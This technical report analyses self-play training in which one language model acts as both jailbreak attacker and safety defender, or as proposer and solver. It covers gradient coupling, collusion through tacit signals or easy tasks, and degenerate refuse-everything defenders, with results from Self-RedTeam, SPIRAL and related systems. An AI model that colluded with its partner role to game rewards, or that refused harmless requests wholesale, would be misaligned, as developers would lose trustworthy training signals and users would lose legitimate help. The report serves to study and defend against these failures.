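# Collusion and gradient coupling when one set of weights is trained in opposing roles

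## One model trained in two opposing roles

In self-play, a model learns from games or tasks in which the other party is itself or a copy of itself. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaGo later used self-play for Go. Both sides have the same job in those games, but in self-play with language models they often have different jobs. For example, one side writes harmful requests and the other has to refuse them, or one side sets problems and the other solves them. Developers often train a single set of weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) for both roles and use a prompt to assign the role. The model might then learn to coordinate across its roles in a way that spoils the training. An update made for one role might also change how the model behaves in the other, whether or not developers want it to.

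*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. In one episode, the model receives a seed request, such as to develop a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it to disguise it, as instructed. The same model then receives the disguised request under the defender's instruction and writes a reply. A separate classifier labels the reply as harmful or harmless. If it is harmful, the attack gets a positive reward and the reply a negative one; if it is harmless, the signs swap. Training then uses both texts to update the same weights. After a successful attack, that update makes the model more likely to write such an attack and less likely to give such a reply.

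### Prompts, rewards and the update

The two roles may differ only in the role prompt, the instruction that assigns the model its job. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had one model play both sides of a word game, with one prompt template defining the attacker and another defining the defender.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), sampling one, and repeating until the output ends. Researchers call the resulting distribution over outputs the policy. The role prompt shifts that distribution, so one network can have two quite different policies.

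Training changes the weights with a policy gradient, a rule that makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose the model in role p reads text x and writes output y. The step is then

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x, p), where A = R − b

Here θ is the weights, η is a small step size, and π(y | x, p) is the probability of the output y. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. R is the reward, b is the baseline (the expected reward), and A = R − b is the advantage. The update raises an output's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

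A hypothetical defender replies safely 80% of the time and earns +1 for a safe reply and −1 for a harmful one. Its baseline, the expected reward, is 0.6. A safe reply therefore has an advantage of 0.4 and a harmful one −1.6, so each rare failure counts four times as much as each routine success. The attacker's rewards are the opposite, so its baseline is −0.6 and its advantages are 1.6 for a success and −0.4 for a failure. A single baseline pooled over both roles would be zero, and the defender's routine successes would then count as much as its failures. That is one reason to use a separate baseline for each role. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this for each game in *SPIRAL*, a system that trains models on two-player games. The Self-RedTeam team normalises advantages separately for attacker and defender, and calls this critical for a single model that learns from opposite rewards.

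Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several outputs for the same prompt and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. An output is reinforced only if its reward is above that average, so none is reinforced when all of them earn the same reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender with GRPO, sets the advantage to zero in that case. A solver therefore learns nothing from a task it gets right on every attempt, even though it earns full reward.

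In the episode above, the classifier's verdict gives a zero-sum reward, so one role's gain is exactly the other role's loss. The standard solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their idealised game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. If one prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything.

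The definition assumes that each side can change alone. That assumption is doubtful when the two sides share weights because, as La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, the attacker cannot adapt without altering the defender too. An equilibrium between two independent players may therefore poorly describe the result of training one network in both roles.

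### Attackers with defenders, proposers with solvers

A survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, defines self-play as training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. This definition covers two kinds of systems, which differ in how much the roles can coordinate.

The attacker-defender family includes Self-RedTeam, SPIRAL's games (tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation), and the word game of Cheng and colleagues, in which the attacker tries to make the defender say a secret word. It also includes *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), another safety system with one shared model. In that system, an outside judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for how badly it violates the safety rules, and the training code turns that score into complementary rewards for the two roles. The central reward is zero-sum in all of these systems.

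Proposers and solvers are only partly opposed. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes small coding tasks and then attempts them. A Python executor acts as the verifier, deciding whether each answer is correct. The proposer earns more for harder tasks but nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right, so its reward depends on the solver sometimes succeeding. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* applies the same idea to bugs by having one model alternate between breaking programs and fixing them, with unit tests to check the repairs.

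### Why developers share the weights

The most obvious reason to use one model for both roles is to save memory. Training a network requires storing its weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running statistics, and a second network of the same size roughly doubles the memory needed. Liu, Yu and colleagues give efficient use of GPU memory as a reason for SPIRAL's shared policy. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), which presents a training framework that supports shared, partly shared and separate models, says that separate models encourage specialisation but need more memory and computation. In Self-RedTeam, self-play needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on fixed attacks, but it takes about 44–48% more time because the model has to write the attacks during training.

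However, LoRA adapters have weakened this argument, because they let a developer keep the roles separate without needing two full networks. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, and each role can have its own. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses LoRA adapters for both attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues do the same on one frozen base model and report up to 100 times greater parameter efficiency than full fine-tuning.

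Sharing weights also gives the model an opponent of matched strength. In SPIRAL, the model faces its own improvements when it plays the other role, so the difficulty rises automatically. Against a fixed opponent, it might just memorise that opponent's weaknesses. An opponent can also improve without sharing the learner's weights. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) trains alongside a collection of separate defender models, and its success rate dips when they patch a strategy, after which it moves on to new ones. Sharing weights also ensures that neither side falls far behind in general ability, but the two roles can still differ in difficulty. SPIRAL needs its separate baselines partly because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage.

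Transfer between the roles is harder to assess. Knowing how jailbreaks work might help a model recognise them, and writing problems might help it solve them. The closest comparison among these works concerns roles that cooperate. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains a searcher and an answer generator on Qwen3-8B, once with a shared adapter and once with an adapter each. The shared version was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters overtook it and kept widening their lead. The paper's explanation is that sharing first helps skills move between roles and later makes the roles interfere. That fits the curves, but some of the early lead may come from more training rather than transfer. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) notes that in its experiments a shared adapter trains on every role's outputs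 and so takes more optimizer steps per training step than any separate one. If opposed roles differ from cooperating ones in this respect, they would probably interfere sooner.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Collusion is learned behaviour in which the roles coordinate to raise their rewards in a way that defeats the purpose of the training. For example, a proposer might end its question with a certain phrase whenever the answer is 7, and a solver might learn to read the phrase. Both would then earn reward without doing any arithmetic. If this happens, performance should drop in cross-play, a test that pairs one role with a partner from a different training run, because a solver from another run would not know the phrase and would have to do the sum. Cross-play cannot detect collusion in which the proposer sets easy tasks, because any solver can do them. The evidence in that case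 has to be rewards that rise while scores on outside tasks stay flat.

By this definition, the roles can collude only if the rewards let both gain at once. A strictly zero-sum game rules this out, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* argues for its reward scheme on the grounds that it prevents degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve together. The argument holds only for the zero-sum part of a reward. Self-RedTeam, for example, also rewards both roles for correct formatting and rewards the attacker for keeping the intent of the seed request. These additional terms look harmless, but they can rise together, so only the core of the scheme is zero-sum.

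Gradient coupling occurs when an update to one role changes the other role's behaviour through their shared weights. For example, a round of defender training might make the model more reluctant to write anything harmful, which would weaken its attacks even though the update included none. To an observer, this would look like the attacker deliberately holding back to help the defender. A researcher can detect coupling by applying an update computed only from the defender's outputs, then testing the attacker on a fixed set of seed requests before training it again. Any change in the attacker must have come through the weights. The change need not be rewarded, and it can just as easily make both roles worse.

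La Malfa and colleagues write that training one model in both roles can induce "implicit coordination or collusion between roles". They attribute this to a shared update that moves attacker and defender together, which this report calls gradient coupling. One attempt to measure its strength found very little. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compares the attacker's and the defender's gradients on the same episodes by cosine similarity, where a negative value means that the roles pull the weights in opposite directions. The paper claims a structural conflict, which would be nearly the opposite of collusion, but one of its measurements on the shared weights, for malicious prompts, is −0.00505 with a z-score of −1.04, well within what chance would produce.

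Distributional coupling acts through the text that the roles send each other. In *GPT-Red*, the attackers and defenders have separate weights, but each still learns something different when the other changes what it sends. Separating the weights therefore removes gradient coupling but not distributional coupling, which stops when developers train a role on a fixed set of prompts instead of its partner's latest ones. Distributional coupling can do real damage on its own. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, the bug writer drifted away from the bugs that programmers meet in practice, and the model got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing real ones. Unit tests can check that a repair works, but not that the bug is realistic. Two separate models could have drifted in the same way, and since the bugs were getting harder, there is little reason to suspect that the two roles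 were helping each other.

A degenerate solution is a stable outcome that scores well but is useless, such as a defender that refuses everything. La Malfa and colleagues show that such a solution can be a Nash equilibrium of the idealised red-teaming game. Refusal earns zero whatever the prompt, so if the attacker sends only prompts on which no other reply can earn more than zero, neither side gains by changing its strategy. The sign of this failure is that the defender's behaviour doesn't depend on its partner. It refuses requests from any attacker, as well as harmless requests from ordinary users, and a defender with its own weights could learn to do the same. Self-RedTeam counters this by including harmless seed requests, which the attacker rewrites to look dangerous. The defender loses reward for refusing them.

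### Three suspected routes to collusion

Roles that share weights are usually suspected of colluding through easy tasks or tacit signals. The proposer may set tasks that the solver can already do or that the verifier will pass for the wrong reasons. The wording of a task or an attack may also carry information that an outside reader would miss. Such signals are more plausible between roles that share weights than between models with different weights, because the model has the same associations when it reads a phrase as when it writes it.

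The remaining route is mutual leniency, where an attacker might write attacks that its partner can easily refuse, or a model that grades its own answers might mark them generously. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem that does not require collusion, in which a generator and evaluator that share weights have correlated biases, and the evaluator tends to approve the mistakes that the model makes most confidently.

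## How one shared update moves both roles: a game worked by hand and the SPIRAL experiments

We can calculate the strength of gradient coupling for a small training step. In an example red-teaming game, one network with weights θ plays both attacker and defender. The defender receives a reward r, and the attacker receives −r. V is the mean of r over many episodes, so better replies raise V and better attacks lower it.

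### What a step for one role does to the other

Let s_A be the gradient of the log-probability of the attacker's text, and s_D the same for the defender's reply. Training multiplies each by its own role's reward and averages over episodes. This gives the two role-wise gradients:

g_D = E[r s_D]

g_A = −E[r s_A]

E stands for the average, and g_A has a minus sign because the attacker's reward is −r. A joint training step of size η adds η(g_A + g_D) to the weights.

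That sum is not the gradient of V. The probability of an episode is the probability of the attack times the probability of the reply, and a change in θ alters both. The gradient of V is therefore

∇V = E[r (s_A + s_D)] = g_D − g_A

Suppose a developer updates only the defender, adding η g_D to the weights. To first order, V changes by the product of this step and ∇V:

ΔV ≈ η(|g_D|² − g_A·g_D)

The first term is the gain from better replies. The second is gradient coupling, the part of the change that comes from the attacker behaving differently. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, g_A·g_D is negative, so the attacker gets weaker and V rises by more than the gain from better replies. If they point in similar directions, the attacker gets stronger, and when g_A·g_D is larger than |g_D|², a step made for the defender lowers the defender's own score.

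La Malfa and colleagues use a similar expansion to argue that shared weights weaken the attacker, but their notation hides the first term. They define the two roles' objectives as negatives of each other, so with shared weights the full gradients of those objectives sum to zero. The update they analyse is instead the sum of the role-wise gradients. When the formula uses role-wise gradients, their statement that aligned gradients let both roles gain from a defender step is too strong, because the attacker's score rises only if g_A·g_D exceeds |g_D|².

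For a joint step, the dot product drops out:

ΔV ≈ η(g_A + g_D)·(g_D − g_A) = η(|g_D|² − |g_A|²)

To first order, V changes by exactly the same amount as it would if the roles were two separate networks that started as identical copies. Against a fixed attacker, the joint step improves the defender by η(|g_D|² + g_A·g_D), and against a fixed defender it improves the attacker by η(|g_A|² + g_A·g_D). The coupling term, g_A·g_D, is the same in both and cancels when the roles play each other. If it is negative, both roles learn more slowly than they would with their own weights. This slowdown can't be seen in the reward curve, so a researcher has to test each role against a fixed partner to detect it.

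Sharing also changes where training can stop. Separate networks stop only where g_A and g_D are both zero, so neither role can improve with a small step. A shared network stops wherever g_A = −g_D, because the two updates cancel. Both gradients can be large there, so each role could still improve. A defender-only step from such a point would raise V by 2η|g_D|², half from better replies and half from weaker attacks.

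La Malfa and colleagues describe something like this when they write that the gradients collide and the model settles in a stagnant middle ground. They argue that after a successful attack, the update makes the attack more likely and the reply less likely. But the attack and the reply are different texts written under different role prompts, so the two changes conflict only to the extent that s_A and s_D overlap in the weights. After a failed attack, the update makes that attack less likely. They interpret this as the model avoiding prompts it can already handle, but an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail.

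### Which terms would teach collusion

Nothing in these updates rewards the roles for helping each other. To see what would, let the roles have any rewards R_A and R_D, opposite or not, and take the gradient of their sum:

∇E[R_A + R_D] = E[R_A s_A] + E[R_D s_D] + E[R_D s_A] + E[R_A s_D]

The first two terms are the role-wise gradients. The other two would teach collusion, because they credit one role's output with the other role's reward. E[R_D s_A] makes an attack more likely when the defender scores well, and E[R_A s_D] makes a reply more likely when the attacker scores well. Role-wise training leaves these two terms out. In a zero-sum game the summed reward is always zero and so is its gradient, so training on the sum would teach the model nothing.

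A simpler and more harmful mistake would be for the training code to treat the whole episode as one text and credit all of it with r. The update would then be ∇V, which would produce real leniency, because the attacker would learn to write attacks that fail. SPIRAL's update avoids this by crediting each turn only with the return of the player who took it.

In cooperative systems, shared credit is deliberate. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of agents to solve maths problems or search for answers, and gives every agent's output the same reward, based on the team's final result. This makes sense when the agents are supposed to help each other, but it would defeat the purpose of training an attacker against a defender.

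Role-wise credit removes only the direct route to collusion. A role can still learn to help its partner if its own reward depends on the partner's success, as a proposer's often does.

### A game with one parameter

A toy game, invented for this report, shows how coupling can look like leniency. The model has a single adjustable number θ. As attacker, it sends a real attack with probability p = σ(θ) and otherwise sends a harmless request. As defender, it complies with a real attack with probability q = σ(θ − 1). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A successful attack gives the attacker a reward of +1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0. We can think of θ as a general tendency to produce harmful text, so increasing it raises both probabilities.

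At θ = 0, the model sends a real attack half the time and complies with 26.9% of them, so 13.4% of episodes end in a successful attack. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), which gives

g_A = p(1 − p)q = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.269 = +0.067

g_D = −p q(1 − q) = −0.5 × 0.269 × 0.731 = −0.098

The shared update is their sum, −0.031, so training lowers θ and the model attacks less. The attacker was rewarded only for succeeding, and with its own parameter it would have moved by +0.067 and attacked more. An observer might still conclude that it is deliberately holding back to help the defender. The defender also learns less than a third as fast as it would with its own parameter, because it moves by −0.031 instead of −0.098.

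A defender-only step at this point raises V by 0.0163η. About 41% of that gain (0.0066η) comes from the model sending fewer attacks, and the rest comes from better refusals.

The shared update simplifies to pq(q − p). Because q is below p at every θ, the update is always negative and θ keeps falling. By θ = −2, the model sends real attacks in 12% of episodes and complies with 4.7% of them, so attacks succeed in about 0.6% of episodes. The training log would show a 24-fold fall in successful attacks. For an outsider who always sends a real attack, the success rate would fall from 26.9% to 4.7%, which is less than sixfold. The defender has become safer, but part of the fall in the log comes from the model sending fewer real attacks.

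The direction of the drift depends only on whether the probability of attacking or of complying starts out higher. If the defender complies with probability σ(θ + 1) instead, the update at θ = 0 is +0.084. The model then attacks and complies more, even though the defender's reward only penalises compliance. If both probabilities are σ(θ), the two gradients cancel at every θ and the average update is always zero. Starting from θ = 0, a quarter of the episodes would still end in successful attacks, however long training ran.

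The toy game exaggerates the effect of sharing weights, because a model with a single parameter can't treat the roles differently. Suppose each role also has a small parameter of its own, starting at zero, which training adds to θ for that role. The attacker's total then moves by g_A from its own parameter plus g_A + g_D from the shared one, which comes to +0.036, so it attacks more again and the apparent leniency disappears. The defender's total moves by −0.129.

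A language model that reads two different role prompts has far more freedom than this one-parameter game allows. In the game, the cosine between the two gradients is −1, while *Reflections and Fragments* measured one very close to zero for malicious prompts in a real model. At a cosine near zero, the gradients can't cancel unless both are nearly zero. The game shows that coupling can produce something that looks like leniency without any incentive for it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

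### Baselines and the size of each role's update

The calculations above used raw rewards, whereas practical systems subtract a baseline. Subtracting a constant b from the reward does not change the average update, because

E[(R − b)s] = E[R s] − b E[s]

and E[s] is zero. Probabilities add up to one, so a push that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. This is true even if b is a poor estimate of the role's mean reward. One constant baseline for both roles therefore cannot bias the attacker towards leniency.

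It usually does make the updates noisier. If the size of s is unrelated to the reward, the mean square of the update is proportional to

Var(R) + (μ − b)²

where μ is the role's mean reward. For the earlier defender that replied safely 80% of the time, its own baseline of 0.6 leaves only the variance, which is 0.64. With the pooled baseline of zero, the expression is 1.00, or 56% more. The assumption about s matters, though. If the defender had only two possible replies, the rare harmful one would have the larger gradient, and the pooled baseline would actually give the less noisy estimate.

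Many systems also divide the reward by its standard deviation, and for shared weights this matters more. Dividing a role's rewards by a constant rescales its gradient. In a separate network, that only changes how fast the role learns, but in a shared network it changes how much each role contributes to the sum, and so where training goes. In the one-parameter game, multiplying the attacker's gradient by 1.5 changes the update at θ = 0 from −0.031 to +0.003. Training then settles near θ = 0.11, where the model sends real attacks 53% of the time and complies with 29% of them. Both roles could still improve at that point, but their scaled gradients cancel.

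In a strictly zero-sum game, the two roles' rewards have the same spread, so dividing by it favours neither role. Extra rewards, such as the one Self-RedTeam's attacker earns for keeping the seed's intent, break this symmetry. Suppose one role's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the other's 0.1, around the same mean. If a developer normalises them together, the first role's advantages stay ten times larger and its gradient may well dominate the shared weights. Normalising them separately puts the two on the same scale. Either choice affects how much the shared weights serve each role.

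### SPIRAL with and without separate baselines

SPIRAL is the clearest experiment on baselines for opposed roles in one network. Liu and colleagues trained several models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each turn is a full response, with written reasoning followed by a move. The players receive rewards only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A run lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs for the 4B model.

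The method, which the paper calls role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a running average b of the return R for each role in each game:

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R

A = R − b

Three games and two roles give six such baselines, each reflecting roughly the last twenty games. The algorithm updates b before subtracting it, so the advantage is 0.95 times the gap between the return and the old baseline, which is a harmless rescaling. The algorithm does not divide by a standard deviation. Apart from the constant factor, the method leaves the average update unchanged, so any benefit must come from lower noise and how the optimizer responds to it.

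Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to bare moves such as "bet", which Liu and colleagues call thinking collapse. Accuracy fell from 35% to 12% on the maths benchmarks at around step 150, and from 44% to 40% on general reasoning. With the baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and general reasoning accuracy rose from 40% to 47%. The paper is inconsistent about when the collapse happened, placing it within 100 iterations in one passage and after 200 steps in another, but the pattern is large enough that this hardly matters.

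The gradients fit the noise explanation. Their size stayed around 0.1 with the baselines, but without them it spiked erratically and then fell to nearly zero after step 200. A model that writes the same few tokens every time has almost no gradient, because s is close to zero for a nearly certain output, so training can't easily move it out of that state, however badly it plays.

The comparison run used plain REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with no baseline. In a zero-sum game, a baseline pooled across both roles would be about zero anyway, so the experiment is close to a test of role-specific against pooled baselines.

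It is much weaker evidence about shared weights, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a separate network for each player, and noisy gradients can ruin a network even when it has only one role. The collapse looks like a bad solution that training reached because of noisy gradients. Collusion is an even less likely explanation than shared weights, since the rewards are zero-sum and the two players cannot both gain from short answers.

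The collapse was visible in the length of the responses and in the outside tests, but the self-play reward would not have revealed it. Even in the healthy run, the model's win rate against the version from 16 steps earlier stayed at 51–52% while its average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model that collapses in both roles can also win half its games against itself.

### Separate statistics for each agent in Dr. MAS

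Feng and colleagues study the same question for GRPO and for agents that cooperate. Ordinary GRPO computes one mean μ and one standard deviation σ over all attempts at a question and applies them to every agent. Dr. MAS replaces them with the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the rewards that agent k received on the turns when it was active. The paper shows that under ordinary GRPO, the mean square of an agent's gradient contains the factor

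(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

plus a correction for any link between the reward and the size of s, which the paper says is usually small in practice.

The factor can be large when the system calls an agent only in unusual cases. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed and the search agent is active only in the one that fails. With rewards of 1 and 0, μ is 0.875, σ² is 0.109, and μ_k and σ_k are both zero, so the factor is 7. Using separate statistics for each agent removes this spike, but the search agent then learns nothing from that question because all its rewards are equal.

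The problem is milder for two opposed roles with equal numbers of outputs. In the 80% example, the factor is (0.64 + 0.36)/1, which is 1, so pooling does not inflate the gradient. It does dilute the signal, since an update of the same typical size would carry 25% more signal with separate statistics for each role. The gradient spikes in Dr. MAS are therefore weak evidence about zero-sum games.

Feng and colleagues experimented with a solver and a verifier working on maths, and with a team of three agents answering questions by search. They ran each system with shared and with separate weights. The numbers below are accuracies in percent, averaged over 16 sampled answers per question.

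| Task and model | Shared weights, pooled statistics | Shared weights, per-agent statistics | Separate weights, pooled statistics | Separate weights, per-agent statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Separate statistics helped in every case, but by far the largest gain, from 28.0% to 43.8%, came with separate weights. With ordinary GRPO, that system had learned to stop calling its search agent, a degenerate solution that arose even though the roles had neither opposing rewards nor shared weights. On the same task, the system with shared weights reached 41.5% under ordinary GRPO, so sharing weights seems to have prevented the failure in this case.

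The paper also tested the parts of the method on this task. Giving each agent its own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, and giving each its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%. In a cooperative team, the spread of rewards can differ widely between agents, so the scale of the updates matters more than their centre. SPIRAL adjusts only the centre, which is reasonable for its games because the two players in each game have rewards with the same spread.

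### Separate reward channels in AdvGRPO

AdvGRPO, the system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, normalises different rewards within each role. Its attacker and defender are separate models that take turns training, ten steps at a time, so neither role's gradients update the other's weights. GPT-4.1 scores the attacker on how far the defender's reply fulfils the harmful request and on the quality of the attack prompt. The defender earns one minus the attack score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The helpfulness score stops it from refusing everything.

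If a developer adds such rewards together before normalising, the reward with the widest spread dominates. AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately within a group of attempts at the same request, then adds them with chosen weights and normalises the result across the batch. This procedure determines how a role balances its own goals, but it can't make the attacker's update cancel the defender's, which might happen if the two roles shared a network.

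The evidence that separate normalisation helps is modest. Over three training runs, removing it raised the success rate of attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark from 21.8% to 30.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 14.9 points without it and 5.4 with it. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the rate rose from 4.9% to 5.9%. Scores for helpfulness and general knowledge barely changed. The defender receives only one of its two rewards on each request, so removing the normalisation probably affected mainly the attacker, and affected the defender through the attacks it received.

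In the same experiment, the full method trains the attacker alone before the defender joins. When both started untrained, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 32.1%, again with a large spread between runs. The paper attributes this to the defender pulling ahead early, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender's rewards are then nearly all the same, so it has little left to learn from. The two models share no trainable weights and nothing rewards the attacker for failing, yet from the outside the result would look like leniency by the attacker.

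The attackers also drifted towards a narrow set of framings, and two methods for keeping their output varied did not solve this. The paper suggests narrow attacks may explain why the defender remained weak against a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which succeeded 24.0–25.7% of the time after training, down from 39.3%. Low variety in a self-play attacker is therefore poor evidence of gradient coupling, since separate models can develop the same problem.

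*Learning to Attack and Defend* also gives a reason to doubt the toy game's use of a single parameter for both skill at attacking and willingness to produce harm. In conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 60% of HarmBench requests and the trained attacker on 91%. A version whose refusals had been trained away succeeded on only 55%, so greater willingness alone did not improve the attacks. Defender training that makes a shared model less willing to produce harm might therefore leave much of its attacking skill intact, as long as the model doesn't refuse to play the attacker.

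## Self-RedTeam: one model as attacker and defender

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share all their weights, unlike in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. If sharing weights leads an attacker to use weaker attacks against its partner, the effect should appear here. Liu and colleagues released the first version of Self-RedTeam in June 2025, with results mainly for one model. The version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 covers five models from the Llama and Qwen families.

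### From seed request to update

An episode starts with a seed from WildJailbreak, a large set of synthetic safety prompts. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the other half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, the harmless counterpart to a request for a program that deletes government files is a request for a program that reads public ones. The attacker gets a different instruction for each kind of seed.

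In both roles, the model reasons in a marked block before it answers, and the training code hides that block from the other role and from the judge. The defender therefore sees the attacker's disguised request but not the plan behind it. Any signal between the roles would have to be in the public text.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The reward has one part of size h for a harmless reply and another of size k for refusing or answering when appropriate:

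| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + k | −h − k |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without a refusal | h − k | −h + k |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − k | h + k |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + k | −h − k |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − k | −h + k |

On a harmless request, the attacker can gain 2k by provoking a refusal, and a defender that refuses everything loses 2k. Liu and colleagues introduced the k part to encourage nuanced replies instead of blanket refusals, but on harmful requests it favors flat refusals, which earn 2k more than careful, harmless answers.

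The training code then adds the format reward for both roles and the attacker's reward for keeping the seed's intent. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. For the token at position t in an output of T tokens, the advantage before normalisation is

A_t = R − β (KL_t + … + KL_T)

R is the role's total reward, KL_t measures how far the model's prediction at token t has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The code normalises these values within each role, then updates the shared weights using both roles' outputs.

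Some runs also mix in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given replies. The 30,000 examples pair ordinary requests with replies that the starting model wrote, and they help preserve the trained model's ability to chat.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a simpler game. The attacker can send any prompt, and a reward model scores each reply between −1 and 1, with harmful replies below zero and refusals at exactly zero. Since the defender can always refuse, its average score at a Nash equilibrium is at least zero. No prompt can give it a lower average, because the attacker would then switch to that prompt.

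A language model samples its replies, so the bound applies to the average score for each prompt. On prompts that the attacker sends, the defender must be replying as well as it can, so every reply is safe. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, good replies could offset an occasional harmful one in that average. The guarantee also depends on the reward model, because a harmful reply that it scores as safe would not violate the theorem.

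In the implemented game, a refusal no longer scores zero, but this makes the result stronger. A perfect defender would refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one, earning h + k whatever the attacker sent. At any equilibrium of the zero-sum part, the defender would therefore have to earn this maximum on every prompt, so it could not refuse everything.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the format and intent rewards. The latest version of the paper treats these rewards as soft limits on the policies each player may use. The theorem then holds for attackers who stay within those limits, but real attackers don't have to.

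Liu and colleagues now state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one. Even two separate players can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, as in rock-paper-scissors when each player keeps switching to the move that beats whatever the other has been playing. With shared weights, training can also stop where the two roles' updates cancel. The attacker learns only from the attacks it samples, whereas the theorem assumes that it can find the worst possible prompt.

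The trained models are clearly not at such an equilibrium, where no prompt would regularly draw a harmful reply. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak still succeed 14–54% of the time against models trained by self-play. The paper cites the defender's rate of harmless replies to its own attacker, which settles near 100%, as evidence that training gets close. But the defender-only baseline also becomes almost perfect on the fixed set of attacks it trains on, then fails on others.

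### Safety gains and over-refusal

The table compares that baseline with self-play. The first number in each cell is the percentage of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks that succeed, and the second is the percentage of its suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answers.

| Model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play | Defender-only with SFT | Self-play with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
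| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 / 99.2 | 68.1 / 96.5 | 51.0 / 94.8 | 65.5 / 98.5 | 53.9 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 / 99.2 | 59.4 / 98.5 | 31.8 / 94.0 | 56.6 / 99.2 | 48.9 / 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 98.4 | 34.5 / 95.2 | 14.0 / 85.2 | 25.9 / 94.1 | 21.4 / 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 / 99.2 | 69.5 / 94.4 | 53.6 / 91.8 | 43.2 / 89.4 | 24.0 / 80.6 |

The last row starts from an "abliterated" model, a version of Llama edited to remove its refusals. For Qwen2.5-14B, an earlier version of the paper reports 56.4% for defender-only training and 24.7% for self-play. With SFT, the figures are 54.7% and 41.9%.

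Self-play lowers the success of these jailbreaks in every pair, but some of the gain comes from extra caution. For the ordinary Llama without SFT, attack success falls by 20.5 points compared with defender-only training, but the share of harmless requests answered also falls by 10 points. The abliterated model with SFT shows a similar pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success falls by 27.6 points while the share of harmless requests answered falls by only 4.5 points, a result that is hard to explain by caution alone.

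Self-play's advantage is smaller on other benchmarks, especially with SFT. On Qwen2.5-7B with SFT, "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks succeed 22.2% of the time after self-play and 21.4% after defender-only training. For HarmBench's jailbreaks, the rates are 16.1% and 15.9%. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with self-play slightly worse on both. The paper's claim that self-play beats defender-only training on adversarial benchmarks across all models is therefore too strong. The training seeds also come from WildJailbreak, so a gain on that benchmark is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues highlight a best-case safety improvement of 95% across 14 benchmarks.

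Self-play also trains on 50% more samples than the baseline because it adds the attacker's outputs. A fairer baseline would give the defender the same number of samples from a fixed attacker.

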